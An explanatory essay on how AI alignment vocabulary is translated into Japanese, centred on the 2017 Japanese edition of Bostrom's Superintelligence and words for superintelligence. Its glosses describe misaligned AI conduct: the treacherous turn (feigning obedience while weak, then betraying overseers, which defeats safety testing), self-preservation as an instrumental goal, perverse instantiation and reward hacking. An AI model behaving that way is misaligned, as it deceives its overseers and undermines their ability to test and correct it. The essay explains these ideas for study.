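# Translating AI alignment terms into Japanese

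## How Japanese takes in foreign technical words

AI alignment is a field of research on how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that people intend them to pursue. Its researchers write mostly in English, and they have built up a vocabulary of their own, partly by giving ordinary English words a technical sense and partly by coining new ones. Japanese writers who take up these terms have to decide how to render them, and they have decided differently. The same English term may appear in one text spelled out by sound and in another as a compound of Chinese characters. Five terms matter most here:

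- Alignment: making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. (Value alignment is the broader aim that an AI system act in accordance with human values.)
- Superintelligence: an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.
- Corrigibility: the property of an AI system that does not resist correction, change or shutdown.
- Reward hacking: scoring well on the specified reward while defeating its purpose.
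- Mesa-optimization: the case where a trained model is itself an optimizer with an objective of its own.

The Japanese translations differ in how much of these definitions they convey. They may also have affected whether Japanese readers thought the field was about technical problems or general ethics, though this is harder to establish. Assessing either claim requires some knowledge of how Japanese writing works.

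### Scripts and routes

Written Japanese mixes three scripts. Kanji are Chinese characters, each with a meaning and one or more pronunciations. Hiragana and katakana are two sets of signs for the same sounds, with each sign standing roughly for a syllable. Writers use hiragana for most of the grammar, such as verb endings and particles, and today use katakana mainly to spell foreign words. Latin letters also appear, mostly in abbreviations such as "AI". Japanese has no spaces between words, so a change of script helps readers see where a word begins, and they usually recognize a katakana word as foreign before working out which word it is.

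A foreign technical term can enter Japanese in five ways. All five are possible for "digital divide", the gap between people with and without access to digital technology.

A writer can spell "digital divide" by sound in katakana, which gives the loanword デジタルデバイド (dejitaru debaido). The sound is only approximate, because most Japanese syllables end in a vowel and the language does not distinguish "l" from "r". Readers who know English can work out the original term, but those who don't will understand only *dejitaru*, which is now an everyday word. The spelling also varies, with some writers preferring ディバイド (dibaido) for the second half.

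A native coinage translates a foreign term's meaning into kanji without keeping its sound. The usual one for "digital divide" is 情報格差 (jōhō kakusa, "information gap"), which joins the ordinary words for information and disparity, so any adult reader can make a fair guess at its meaning. However, the compound leaves out "digital" and could equally describe a village's lack of newspapers.

The hybrid term デジタル格差 (dejitaru kakusa, "digital gap") restores that element and keeps the familiar word for disparity. Such hybrids are easy to make when only one half of an English term has a familiar Japanese equivalent.

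Academic writers in particular may leave "digital divide" in Latin letters in a Japanese sentence, or add it in brackets after a Japanese rendering. This is the most exact solution for readers who know English, but the least helpful for everyone else.

The remaining route is ruby, very small characters printed above or beside a line, normally to show how to pronounce a difficult kanji. A writer can also use ruby to attach a foreign sound to a native word. Katase Kazuo (2012) did this in the title of an article in the December issue of a Tohoku Gakuin University journal, setting the katakana for *dejitaru debaido* in small type over the kanji for *jōhō kakusa*. The reader takes the meaning from the large characters and the pronunciation from the small ones. This works well in print, but in plain text the small characters tend to drop out or land in the middle of the word they belong to.

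Japanese translators have long had to choose between borrowing a foreign word's sound and translating its meaning. Tanomura (2022), in *On'yaku to iyaku*, traces the terms 音訳 (on'yaku, "sound translation") and 意訳 (iyaku, "meaning translation") to the prefatory notes of *Kaitai shinsho* (1774), the anatomy book that Sugita Genpaku and his collaborators translated from Dutch. The balance has since shifted toward sound. Jinnouchi, Tanaka and Aizawa (2012) date the rapid growth of Western loanwords from about the Taishō era (1912–1926) and note that after the Second World War the increase came almost entirely from English. The basic vocabulary of Western scholarship had entered Japanese before this growth, written in kanji.

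### The nineteenth-century coinages

From the 1850s onward, Japanese scholars rapidly translated European law, philosophy and political thought. Saitō Mareshi, a historian of Chinese-character writing, identifies this translation as the background to the sudden increase in kanji words at the start of the modern era in *Atarashii sekai no kotoba to shite no kanji hyōgen* ("Chinese-character expressions as words for a new world"). The standard account of individual words is by the translation scholar Yanabu Akira (1928–2018), whose most widely read book appeared in 1982. In it, he sorted ten words by origin. Translators coined, or all but coined, the words for society, individual, modernity, beauty, love and existence. The words for nature, right, freedom and "he/she" already existed in Japanese, and translators added new meanings to them. Uetani discusses the book's argument in detail in *On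 Thinking of Society by Using the Japanese Concept of 'Syakai'*.

"Society" was particularly hard to translate. The English word can mean a circle of companions or a much wider association of individuals who are mostly strangers to one another. Japanese had several words for the first sense but none for the second. According to Yanabu, this was because Japan had no such association, and people within a domain or a country existed as members of a rank.

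Fukuzawa Yukichi, one of the most influential writers on the West in that period, at first tried to translate "society" without a new word. He took 交際 (kōsai, "keeping company"), an everyday term for dealings between people, and extended it to 人間交際 (ningen kōsai, "human dealings"). He also wrote of the *kōsai* of a family, or of lord and retainer, which readers found odd because *kōsai* implied separate persons on an equal footing. Yanabu thinks the oddness was deliberate, because it might lead readers to ask what it would take for the phrase to make sense. Thinking of Japanese life as a set of dealings between persons also led Fukuzawa himself to see unequal power in all of them, between men and women, parents and children, teachers and pupils. But this approach still did not capture what "society" meant, and in time he too adopted the new compound 社会 (shakai, "association-gathering").

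The word for "individual" has a similar history. Fukuzawa first used the plain 人 (hito, "person") and tried to extend its meaning through context. Later he turned to a stiff four-character compound, which was eventually shortened to its last two characters, 個人 (kojin, "single person"). Yanabu regards both episodes as defeats. *Shakai* matches "society" by definition, since its only purpose is to translate that word, but it had no everyday uses from which a reader could learn what it meant. Translators could now write *shakai* every time without hesitating over the English word.

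In two more of Yanabu's cases, a translated term was shortened to two characters. Yanabu (2009), in *Translation in Japan*, recounts how Nishi Amane rendered "philosophy" as 希哲学 (kitetsugaku, "hope-wisdom-study"), with the first character standing for the Greek *philo-*, love. Nishi knew that Socrates had used *philo-* to set himself apart from the sophists, but the character soon disappeared, leaving 哲学 (tetsugaku, "wisdom-study"). "Economy" began as 経世済民 (keisei saimin, "ordering the world and saving the people") and shrank to 経済 (keizai, "ordering-saving"), from which many Japanese today cannot recover the sense at all. Yanabu attributes these changes to a preference in Japanese for two-character words, strong enough that meaning is sacrificed for form. The preference is ancient. The Japanese version of the essay, *Nihon ni okeru hon'yaku zōgo* ("Translation coinages in Japan"), cites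 a court order of 713 that place names should have two auspicious characters. The province of Ki, whose single character meant "tree", became Kii, written with two characters that mean nothing together.

### Yanabu's cassette effect

Yanabu argued from cases like these that readers imagine a translation word holds an important meaning even when they don't know what it is. He called this the cassette effect, after the French word for a small jewel box, because people who cannot see inside a pretty, closed box imagine that it holds something precious.

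In Yanabu's account, a translator coins a compound and gives it the definition of the foreign word. Most readers do not know the foreign word, and the characters tell them little, because kanji convey meaning well for concrete things such as trees but badly for abstract ideas from another culture. Readers do not notice the gap because they assume that any word in their own language has a meaning. They conclude that this one has a meaning too, probably a deep one, which they have not yet grasped. In *Symmetry, Asymmetry*, Yanabu insists that readers are drawn to the word because they do not understand it, not despite this.

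Yanabu says that people therefore overuse such words and stop thinking when they reach one. When somebody asks what a thing is or why it happens and somebody else answers with an abstract noun, both feel that the matter is settled. He says people also judge the word before they understand it, sometimes with hostility. Uetani points out that merely using *shakai* could once mark a person in Japan as a dangerous thinker. Yanabu did not think the effect wholly bad, however, because it let Japan accept foreign ideas first and make sense of them afterwards. He considered this a reasonable order for any meeting of cultures.

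The cassette effect depends on an impressive word whose meaning its audience cannot work out, whatever the script, so it is no reason to prefer either kanji or katakana. Yanabu developed the claim mainly from native coinages in kanji, which are commonly assumed to explain themselves. One of his katakana examples is a television commercial that boasts of a drink's 1,000 milligrams of タウリン (taurin, "taurine"), a word that very few viewers can explain and that sounds healthier as a result. He finds the same effect in Buddhist believers who bow lower because they cannot follow the sutra, and in the Greek and Latin terms of European scholarship.

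There are reasons to be cautious about this claim. Yanabu supported it with word histories and anecdotes, but in these essays he does not compare readers who met a concept under an obscure name with those who met it under a clear one. The effect is also supposed to produce both fascination and fear, so almost any strong reaction to a vague word will seem to confirm it.

Another difficulty is that the cassette effect may fade as a word becomes familiar. Wakabayashi (2009), in *Translational Japanese*, traces 自由 (jiyū, "following oneself"), which meant something like selfishness until Nakamura Keiu's 1872 translation of Mill's *On Liberty* helped establish it as the word for liberty. She considers that equivalent thoroughly naturalized by now. If she is right, readers do come to understand such words, and the effect describes a word's early use. Yanabu partly agrees. He says the effect appears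 when people meet a new coinage or first learn a difficult word, but adds that what they eventually understand may differ from the original. Wakabayashi also reports a 2004 study by Yuri Furuno of a related claim of Yanabu's, that any Japanese reader can recognize a translated text as a translation. Some of Furuno's subjects could not. This doesn't refute the cassette effect, but it shows that Yanabu's claims about readers need to be tested with actual readers.

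Yanabu notes in passing that people understand *keizai* ("economy") from the definition they learned at school and from context. In the Japanese version, Yanabu adds that English speakers seem to learn "economy" in the same way. Few of them know that its Greek roots have to do with running a household. People therefore commonly use technical words without understanding their parts, and a reader's understanding depends on getting a definition and good examples along with the term. A researcher who reads papers will probably get these, but someone who sees the term in a headline is much less likely to.

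### Four tests for a rendering

The best-known principles for forming good terms are in ISO 704, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO (2000) lists seven: transparency, consistency, appropriateness, linguistic economy, derivability, linguistic correctness and preference for native language. The current edition, *Terminology work* (2022), applies to scientific, technological, legal and administrative fields. Four practical tests for a Japanese rendering can start from these seven principles.

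A term is transparent if its parts let a newcomer guess its meaning, and opaque if they don't. Much depends on who the newcomer is. The American Translators Association gives the example of *microprolactinoma*, which a doctor would immediately recognise as a small tumour that affects the hormone prolactin, but most patients would not. At the other extreme, it cites a fruit-fly gene called *Cheap Date*, a name that makes sense only once you know that flies with the mutation are susceptible to alcohol. For Japanese, the relevant newcomer is an educated adult who reads kanji fluently and has some school English. Surveys of loanword comprehension give an idea of how much that English helps them understand.

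A Japanese rendering of a technical term can be hard to search for if it isn't distinct enough. ISO's list of principles does not mention search engines, but the standard has headings on monosemy, where a term stands for only one concept, and homonymy, where different words share a form. If a writer reuses an everyday word, the technical sense is hard to find among the ordinary ones. Katakana can merge words that English keeps apart, as with ライト (raito), which is used for both "light" and "right", and variant spellings such as *debaido* and *dibaido* split the search results. Kanji compounds are usually distinct in writing but less so in speech. For example, 科学 ("science") and 化学 ("chemistry") are both pronounced kagaku.

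A Japanese rendering of "alignment" is more useful if writers can form a verb and a negative from it, a property ISO calls derivability. English-speaking researchers talk about aligning a model and about misaligned models at least as often as they talk about alignment, so Japanese writers would have to paraphrase if the rendering worked only as a noun. The verb is seldom a problem, because する (suru, "do") turns most nouns of action into verbs, whether they are in kanji or in katakana. Negatives are harder. Kanji compounds readily take prefixes such as 非 (hi-, "non-"), as in 非公式 (hi-kōshiki, "unofficial"), but these prefixes often sound awkward with katakana loanwords. A writer may then have to borrow the English negative as a second loanword or express the negation in a phrase.

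*Does it carry misleading associations?* This comes closest to appropriateness on ISO's list. The risk is greatest when translators give an old word a new meaning. Uetani's example is *jiyū*, which keeps its older sense of doing as one pleases alongside the imported sense of liberty. Japanese speakers can therefore accuse someone of having "mistaken" freedom, meaning that the person is being selfish. English has separate words for the two senses, so speakers can't shift between them in this way. A rendering can pass the transparency test and still fail this one if newcomers confidently guess the wrong meaning.

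The tests leave out ISO's preference for native language because it would settle the choice between kanji and katakana before anyone had compared them. Linguistic economy matters mainly as a limit on length. The ATA observes that short terms are usually less transparent, but a rendering that spelled out the whole definition would be too long to use. The tests can also conflict. A katakana loanword may be free of old associations because it is opaque, while a compound of common kanji may have a meaning that is easy to guess but be almost impossible to search for.

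## The vocabulary of the Japanese edition of Bostrom's Superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in English in 2014. The book argues that machines far more intelligent than people would be hard to control, and it uses many named concepts, some Bostrom's own and some from earlier writers. Its Japanese translator, Kurahone Akira, therefore had to find Japanese terms for much of a field's vocabulary at once. The National Diet Library's catalogue dates his translation to November 2017 and lists it at 717 pages. The title keeps the English word "superintelligence", written in katakana.

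Issa Rice's undated *Japanese translation of AI safety terms* lists thirty English terms with their renderings in this edition. Rice wanted the list to help find Japanese discussions of AI safety. Searching for the book's title would miss writers who never mention the book and would return many pages selling it, so searching for individual terms might work better.

Rice leaves the row for "slow takeoff" blank and gives page numbers for 18 of the other 29. The library record independently confirms the rendering of "intelligence explosion", which appears in the title of chapter 4. The other 28 renderings depend on Rice's transcription. The list is also selective, with no row for "Decisive strategic advantage", which Greenville Library's catalogue gives as the title of chapter 5 in the English edition. The table below sorts the 29 renderings by route.

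| English term | 2017 rendering | Reading and literal sense | Route | Page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | 道具的収斂 | dōgu-teki shūren, "tool-like convergence" | Native | |
| Orthogonality thesis | 直交仮説 | chokkō kasetsu, "right-angle hypothesis" | Native | 228 |
| Treacherous turn | 面従腹背 | menjū fukuhai, "face obeys, belly disobeys" | Native | |
| Intelligence explosion | 知能爆発 | chinō bakuhatsu, "intelligence explosion" | Native | |
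| Self-preservation | 自己保存 | jiko hozon, "self-preservation" | Native | |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 整合性のある外挿的意志 | seigōsei no aru gaisō-teki ishi, "extrapolated will that has consistency" | Native | 444 |
| Updateless decision theory | 非更新型決定論 | hi-kōshin-gata ketteiron, "non-updating determinism" | Native | 470 |
| Differential technological development | 技術開発の差別的進展 | gijutsu kaihatsu no sabetsu-teki shinten, "discriminatory progress of technology development" | Native | 485 |
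| Mindcrime | マインド・クライム | maindo kuraimu, "mind crime" | Katakana | |
| Paperclip AI | ペーパークリップAI | pēpākurippu AI, "paperclip AI" | Katakana | |
| Agent | エージェント | ējento, "agent" | Katakana | |
| Genie | ジーニー | jīnī, "genie" | Katakana | 316 |
| Sovereign | ソブリン | soburin, "sovereign" | Katakana | 316 |
| Tool-AIs | ツールタイプのAI | tsūru taipu no AI, "tool-type AI" | Katakana | 322 |
| Mind uploading | 精神アップロード | seishin appurōdo, "mind upload" | Hybrid | 75 |
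| Infrastructure profusion | インフラの灌流と浪費 | infura no kanryū to rōhi, "perfusion and waste of infrastructure" | Hybrid | |
| Perverse instantiation | 偏屈なインスタンシエイション | henkutsu na insutanshieishon, "cranky instantiation" | Hybrid | |
| Failure mode | 不具合モード | fuguai mōdo, "defect mode" | Hybrid | |
| The control problem | コントロール問題 | kontorōru mondai, "control problem" | Hybrid | |
| Boxing method | 閉じ込めメソッド | tojikome mesoddo, "shutting-in method" | Hybrid | 276 |
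| Multipolar scenario | 多極シナリオ | takyoku shinario, "many-pole scenario" | Hybrid | 337 |
| Pascalian wager | パスカルの賭け | Pasukaru no kake, "Pascal's bet" | Hybrid | 470 |
| Pascalian mugging | パスカルの強奪 | Pasukaru no gōdatsu, "Pascal's robbery" | Hybrid | 470 |
| Timeless decision theory | タイムレス決定論 | taimuresu ketteiron, "timeless determinism" | Hybrid | 470 |
| Fast takeoff | ファストな離陸 | fasuto na ririku, "fast takeoff" | Hybrid | 508 |
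| Hardware overhang | ハードウェアの突出的進歩 | hādowea no tosshutsu-teki shinpo, "protruding progress of hardware" | Hybrid | 508 |
| Whole brain emulation | 全頭脳模倣型知能(全脳エミュレーション) | zen-zunō mohō-gata chinō, "whole-brain-imitating intelligence"; zen-nō emyurēshon, "whole-brain emulation" | Double | 75 |
| Oracle | オラクル、託宣 | orakuru, "oracle"; takusen, "divine message" | Double | 310 |
| Superorganism | 超個体、スーパーオーガニズム | chō-kotai, "super-individual"; sūpāōganizumu, "superorganism" | Double | 377 |

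Twelve of the terms are hybrids, eight are native and six are in katakana. In three cases Kurahone gave two renderings side by side. The mixture follows no obvious policy. Timeless and updateless decision theory are closely related, and Rice found both on page 470, but "timeless" is in katakana and "updateless" is in kanji, so a reader who knew neither theory would have no reason to connect them.

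### Words the sciences had already translated

The native renderings work best where the English term comes from mathematics or science, because Japanese had settled equivalents for those words long before 2017. *Chokkō*, used for "orthogonality" in the orthogonality thesis, is the normal mathematical word for lines that meet at right angles. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) treats intelligence and final goals as two such axes, so that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. Japanese and English readers alike have to infer independence from the idea of right angles.

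The second half of the term is less exact. A *kasetsu* is a hypothesis, a claim that awaits a test, whereas Bostrom argues for a thesis about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. The thesis is not a prediction about which ones engineers will build, and "hypothesis" may wrongly suggest that observations would settle it. This loss is small compared with what the term preserves, and the term is short and distinctive enough to search for.

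Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal. *Shūren* ("convergence") suits this well because Japanese biologists use it for convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at similar traits. *Dōgu-teki* is an established scholarly word for "instrumental", but a newcomer will see "tool-like" in it and may think of AI as a tool. The term is also awkward to search for because the last character of *shūren* is outside the government's list for general use, so many publications write it in hiragana, and some writers would choose another word for convergence.

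Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that an AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Kurahone translates "coherent" with a phrase about consistency and "extrapolated" as *gaisō-teki*, from the mathematical word for extending a pattern beyond the known data. Rice notes that Wikipedia uses a different translation, 一貫推定意志 (ikkan suitei ishi, "consistent estimated will"). It is shorter and easier to use in a sentence than Kurahone's clumsy phrase, but less accurate, because *suitei* suggests estimating a will that people already have, while the proposal concerns one that nobody has yet formed.

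Kurahone seems to have distrusted the katakana word for whole brain emulation, and put a native Japanese phrase in front of it as an explanation. The phrase changes the concept in two ways. Whole brain emulation is a procedure in which engineers would scan a brain and run a model of its workings on a computer, but the phrase names the intelligence that results. *Mohō* also means imitation, which can be limited to outward behaviour, and a program could imitate a person's conversation without reproducing anything of the brain. The katakana in brackets corrects both problems for readers who know what "emulation" means.

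The translator simplified at least one term that had a scientific equivalent in Japanese. Chapter 4 of the English book is titled "The kinetics of an intelligence explosion", after the branch of chemistry that studies reaction rates. The Japanese title uses 速さ (hayasa, "speed"), which any reader understands and which covers much of the chapter's subject.

### Bostrom's metaphors

Kurahone translated "treacherous turn" with the four-character idiom *menjū fukuhai*. JapanesePod101, a language-teaching site, glosses the characters as face, comply, abdomen and disobey, and the online dictionary jpdb defines the idiom as pretending to obey while secretly betraying someone. An educated reader will recognize it at once. The idiom also conveys the show of obedience, which the English phrase leaves out.

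Bostrom's term, however, refers to an event. *Treacherous Turn*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI risk, describes an AI system that pretends to be aligned while it is weak and turns on humanity once it has enough power to pursue its real objective safely. The idiom describes a continuing state in which the face and the belly differ, which may last a whole career without any such turn.

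This matters for anyone testing an AI system. An official guilty of *menjū fukuhai* is already betraying his superior, so a careful investigator might catch him. But an AI system that is waiting for its chance may have done nothing wrong yet, and its behaviour so far could be identical to that of a system with no such plan. Bostrom therefore doubts that good behaviour in tests can show that a powerful system is safe. A reader who knows only the idiom understands the deceit but can easily miss this difficulty. Rice makes the more practical complaint that a search for the idiom will not bring up pages about AI safety.

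"Perverse instantiation" is translated less well, with *henkutsu* for "perverse". Bostrom uses the term for cases where a superintelligence satisfies the stated goal in a way that its programmers never intended. For example, a superintelligence told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. The idea is closely related to reward hacking, and "perverse" describes the outcome, as it does in "perverse incentive". *Henkutsu* normally describes a stubborn, difficult person. It therefore suggests that the machine is bad-tempered, though the problem in Bostrom's example is that the machine follows its instructions to the letter.

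The katakana half, *insutanshieishon*, transliterates "instantiation", the realization of an abstract description in a concrete case, which is a rare word in English too. Programmers have a shorter Japanese form, インスタンス化 (*insutansu-ka*, "making into an instance"), but most other readers will understand neither. *Insutanshieishon* also has an equally natural spelling with a long-vowel mark, so a search for one spelling would miss the other. Something like 歪んだ実現 (*yuganda jitsugen*, "distorted realization") would have been clearer to a newcomer, though it looks less like a technical term.

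The Japanese edition translates "fast takeoff" as *fasuto ririku*, which sounds odd to a Japanese reader. *Ririku* is the ordinary word for an aircraft leaving the ground, and the loanword *fasuto* is most familiar from fixed compounds such as "fast food". Japanese has several everyday words for "fast", but the translator may have avoided them because the phrase would then have sounded like a remark about aeroplanes. The odd wording at least makes it clear that the term needs a definition, as it does in English. Bostrom means a passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, too quickly for people to respond.

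Rice cites page 508 for this term, although chapter 4 is about the speed of the takeoff. The entry probably comes from a later passage, and Kurahone may have worded the idea differently when he first introduced it.

"Failure mode" had an established counterpart in Japanese engineering, 故障モード (koshō mōdo, "breakdown mode"), but Kurahone preferred *fuguai*. *Fuguai* covers any defect or malfunction, and companies like it because it is mild. Bostrom's failure modes include the end of humanity, so such a mild word does not fit well in chapter 8, whose English title, according to Greenville Library, is "Is the default outcome doom?"

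Four of the katakana and double renderings name the types of AI that Bostrom compares in chapter 10. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign pursues broad aims without waiting for orders. A tool-AI is software that does not act as an agent. *Jīnī*, for "genie", is clear to anyone who has seen Disney's *Aladdin*. *Takusen*, for "oracle", means the message that a god sends through a medium, so it describes the answer rather than the system that gives it.

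*Soburin* is harder to judge. Japanese readers mostly meet it in financial news about government bonds, where it doesn't suggest a machine acting on its own authority. The obvious native word is 主権者 (*shukensha*, "holder of sovereignty"), but under the postwar constitution the holders of sovereignty are the people, and the word now often means citizens as voters. The loanword is opaque but looks like the better choice, because *shukensha* would have been easy to understand but quite misleading when applied to a machine.

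### Renderings that dictionaries put in doubt

Four renderings look like mistakes, some more serious than others. The clearest is *ketteiron*, which is used for "decision theory" in both terms that contain the phrase. Jisho, an online dictionary, translates it as "determinism", the view that given prior conditions nothing else could have happened. The usual Japanese for decision theory is one character longer, 決定理論 (*kettei riron*). Kurahone probably chose *ketteiron* because *-ron* does mean "theory" in many compounds, including the word for the theory of evolution.

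Readers may not notice the mistranslation. Timeless and updateless decision theory are accounts of how an agent should choose, especially when someone else can predict the choice. Philosophers discuss determinism in connection with such cases, so "timeless determinism" sounds like a plausible doctrine about fate, and a reader could go on for pages without suspecting that the subject is rational choice.

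*Sabetsu-teki* is a poor choice for "differential" in the phrase for differential technological development, although dictionaries give it some support. The adjective usually describes unfair treatment, as in the phrases for discriminatory remarks and discriminatory treatment, and the dictionary page *Word Meaning 差別的* translates it as "discriminatory" or "discriminative". In defense of the choice, Kurahone could point out that the same page lists technical compounds in which the noun *sabetsu* means "differential", one for a type of erosion and another for customs duties, and that Jisho gives "distinction" and "differentiation" ahead of discrimination against people. Bostrom proposes that societies speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first, but someone who saw the Japanese phrase in a headline would probably think it referred to discrimination.

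The third case is "infrastructure profusion". In Bostrom's scenario, an AI system with a modest goal, such as making paperclips, turns much of the universe within its reach into equipment for pursuing it. "Profusion" means great abundance, but the Japanese edition uses *kanryū*, the word for "perfusion". The online dictionary Kyoubenkyou marks *kanryū* as a medical term and ranks it only about 196,600th by frequency. The US National Cancer Institute defines perfusion as bathing an organ or tissue with a fluid. The two English words are so similar that a misreading seems the most likely cause. However, the characters in *kanryū* mean "pour" and "flow", and Kurahone may have wanted an image of equipment flooding outward.

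He also added *rōhi*, "waste", which has no counterpart in the English. Many readers will rely on this half of the term because it is the half they know. It conveys the human view of the outcome quite well. But relative to the system's goal, nothing is wasted, because every extra machine makes success slightly more certain, which is why the system builds so many.

"Hardware overhang" poses a different problem, because each word of the rendering is accurate enough but the combination loses the term's meaning. An overhang exists when computers are already more powerful than AI software needs. Once somebody writes the missing software, it can run immediately in very many copies or at great speed, which is one route to a fast takeoff. *Tosshutsu* can mean sticking out beyond the surroundings, but joined to *shinpo*, "progress", it suggests only that hardware has improved remarkably. The reader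 misses the idle capacity that makes the situation dangerous.

### What lasted, and what was missing

Several of these renderings are in use today. *Ējento* is the standard word for "agent" in Japanese AI writing, and *Pasukaru no kake* and *chō-kotai* are the normal names in philosophy and biology. But all three were current before 2017, so Kurahone is not the reason they are used. *Chinō bakuhatsu* would also be weak evidence of his influence, because almost any translator would render "intelligence explosion" that way. Finding *henkutsu na insutanshieishon* in a later text would be much better evidence, because another writer is unlikely to come up with it independently.

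Rice notes competing translations for two of the terms: Wikipedia's version of coherent extrapolated volition, and 精神転送 (*seishin tensō*, "mind transfer") for mind uploading. The edition had evidently not settled the vocabulary by the time Rice compiled the list. It is unclear how far later writers adopted its more distinctive choices, including *chokkō kasetsu* and *menjū fukuhai* in their AI senses.

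The Japanese edition uses a loanword for Bostrom's "control problem", *kontorōru mondai*. The problem includes both limiting what a superintelligence can do and shaping its goals. Japanese engineers call control 制御 (*seigyo*, "regulation"), the word they use for thermostats and autopilots, while control over people is more often 支配 (*shihai*, "domination"). The loanword covers both senses and is widely familiar. Kurahone would have linked the subject to an existing branch of engineering if he had used *seigyo*, but he might also have made it sound like a matter of building better regulators, with little room for the question of what goals the machine has.

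Rice's table has no row for alignment, corrigibility, reward hacking or mesa-optimization. The table is selective, so the edition may still contain some of these terms, though not mesa-optimization, which dates from 2019. The other three became common among researchers mainly after Bostrom had written his book. Much of what researchers now call alignment falls under the part of his control problem that deals with shaping a system's goals. A Japanese reader who learned the subject from this edition would have learned a term for controlling a superintelligence, but would probably have had to look elsewhere for the word "alignment".

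## Words for superintelligence

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. A chess program does not qualify because chess is only one domain. A machine that merely matched a competent adult at every kind of mental work would not qualify either. Most researchers would call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), in Japanese 汎用人工知能 (han'yō jinkō chinō, "general-purpose artificial intelligence"). Bostrom's definition covers only performance. It does not specify the intellect's goals or what the intellect consists of, so an enhanced biological brain could qualify in principle.

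The singularity is an event rather than a kind of mind, usually the point at which machines improve technology too quickly for people to follow or predict. In Japanese it is シンギュラリティ (shingyurariti, "singularity") or 技術的特異点 (gijutsu-teki tokuiten, "technological singular point"). A superintelligence that arrived over many decades might involve no singularity, but the two ideas are easy to confuse. In one of the publisher's online contents lists for Bostrom's book, chapter 4 is titled "Singularity Dynamics", although its English title refers to an intelligence explosion.

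### The native coinages

The main native coinage is 超知能 (chō-chinō, "super-intelligence"). It predates Kurahone's translation of Bostrom, since NTT Publishing used it in 2016 in the subtitle of a translated book by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. The second half, *chinō*, also appears in 人工知能 (jinkō chinō, "artificial intelligence"), a term familiar to newspaper readers.

The prefix is less simple because it has two meanings. The same character appears in the verb 超える (koeru, "to exceed"), and in technical words it often marks something past a limit, as in 超音速 (chō-onsoku, literally "super-sound-speed"), or "supersonic". Elsewhere it means only a high degree. A skyscraper is a 超高層ビル (chō-kōsō biru, "super-high-storey building"), and in casual speech 超かわいい (chō kawaii) means "really cute". A reader can therefore take *chō-chinō* as intelligence beyond some limit, presumably the human one,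 or simply as a great deal of intelligence. Only the first reading is close to Bostrom's definition, but the compound doesn't specify the limit, and neither does the English "super-".

The slang use of *chō* probably won't distract readers much, because it mostly goes before adjectives and *chinō* is a noun. Readers are more likely to be distracted by 超能力 (*chō-nōryoku*, "super-ability"), the ordinary word for psychic powers, which looks similar enough to make *chō-chinō* seem faintly paranormal.

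Bostrom's Japanese publisher chose a stronger word for the subtitle of the 2017 edition, which the National Diet Library's catalogue gives as 超絶AIと人類の命運 (chōzetsu AI to jinrui no meiun, "transcendent AI and the fate of humankind"). *Chōzetsu* means surpassing everything else. It appears in the Japanese title of Liszt's *Transcendental Études*, and it too has become a slang intensifier. The word defines superintelligence poorly, but the publisher makes the meaning clear in the blurb in the same record, which asks what will happen when an AI appears whose intelligence far surpasses that of humans.

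The English subtitle is "Paths, dangers, strategies", and Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, likewise reviews the book as a study of future technologies and the risks they may pose to civilization. The Japanese subtitle conveys that humanity's fate is in question but omits the strategies, so someone browsing in a bookshop would not learn from it that anyone has proposals for influencing that fate.

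A second coinage, 超知性 (chō-chisei, "super-intellect"), differs by one character. *Chinō* is the word used in intelligence tests and studies of clever animals, while *chisei* is closer to "intellect" and suggests a cultivated, reflective mind. Since Bostrom's definition begins with the word "intellect", *chō-chisei* is arguably the more literal choice. But a newcomer might expect a machine with *chisei* to have too much judgement to turn the world into paperclips, and according to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't guarantee such judgement. *Chinō* fits the thesis better because it suggests little beyond ability.

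The longest native form, 人工超知能 (*jinkō chō-chinō*, "artificial super-intelligence"), is the usual expansion of ASI. It excludes enhanced human brains, but this matters little because nearly all current discussion is about machines. A search for 超知能 (*chō-chinō*) also finds the longer term, which contains it.

### Katakana and Latin letters

The 2017 edition's main title, スーパーインテリジェンス (*sūpāinterijensu*, "superintelligence"), should be clear to anyone with good English. Other readers will know its two parts in unrelated senses. *Sūpā* on its own means a supermarket, and *interijensu* appears in Japanese newspapers mostly in connection with spying. Nobody will seriously combine those meanings, but the word helps a newcomer much less than *chō-chinō* does. Searches for it also bring up the bookselling pages that Rice wanted to avoid.

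The meaning of ASI is harder to guess and the term is harder to search for, because some organizations have the same initials. Readers who know AI and AGI can at least see that ASI is a related term.

For superintelligence, writers mainly need an adjective, as in "superintelligent AI", and rarely need the verbs and negatives that are important for "alignment". *Chō-chinō* can go directly before "AI" unchanged, but the katakana word is too long to do this comfortably.

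### SoftBank's ASI

The term ASI is probably well known in Japan largely because of Son Masayoshi, the founder and chief executive of the investment company SoftBank Group. In October 2023 he told an audience of SoftBank's business customers that AGI would arrive within ten years and have ten times the combined wisdom of humankind. He said ASI would follow ten years later, with ten thousand times humankind's wisdom. For "wisdom" he used 叡智 (*eichi*), a grander word than *chinō*. He explained the larger figure by saying that people would be to ASI as goldfish are to people, since a goldfish has roughly one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person.

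The meaning of these figures soon changed. AI News (2024) reported that at SoftBank's annual meeting in Tokyo on 21 June 2024, Son said he expected AI one to ten times smarter than humans by 2030 and 10,000 times smarter by 2035. AGI now meant the equal of a human genius, at most about ten times as capable as an average person, whereas it had previously been measured against all of humanity. The multiple for ASI was unchanged, but Son now expected ASI about eight years earlier. The Japan Times (2024) used yet another comparison, describing the goal as AI thousands of times smarter than any human.

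These multiples are hard to interpret. Researchers can count neurons, but they have no unit for measuring whether one mind has 10,000 times the wisdom of another. The goldfish comparison is also between individual brains, though Son was talking about the sum of all human wisdom. Bostrom's definition avoids the difficulty because it contains no multiple. Applying it would mean comparing a system's work with that of people across nearly all fields, and the system might qualify with a small fraction of the ability Son had in mind. However, "greatly exceeds" is vague, and a listener could take it to mean the gap between an average person and a brilliant one, a misreading that Son's goldfish comparison prevents.

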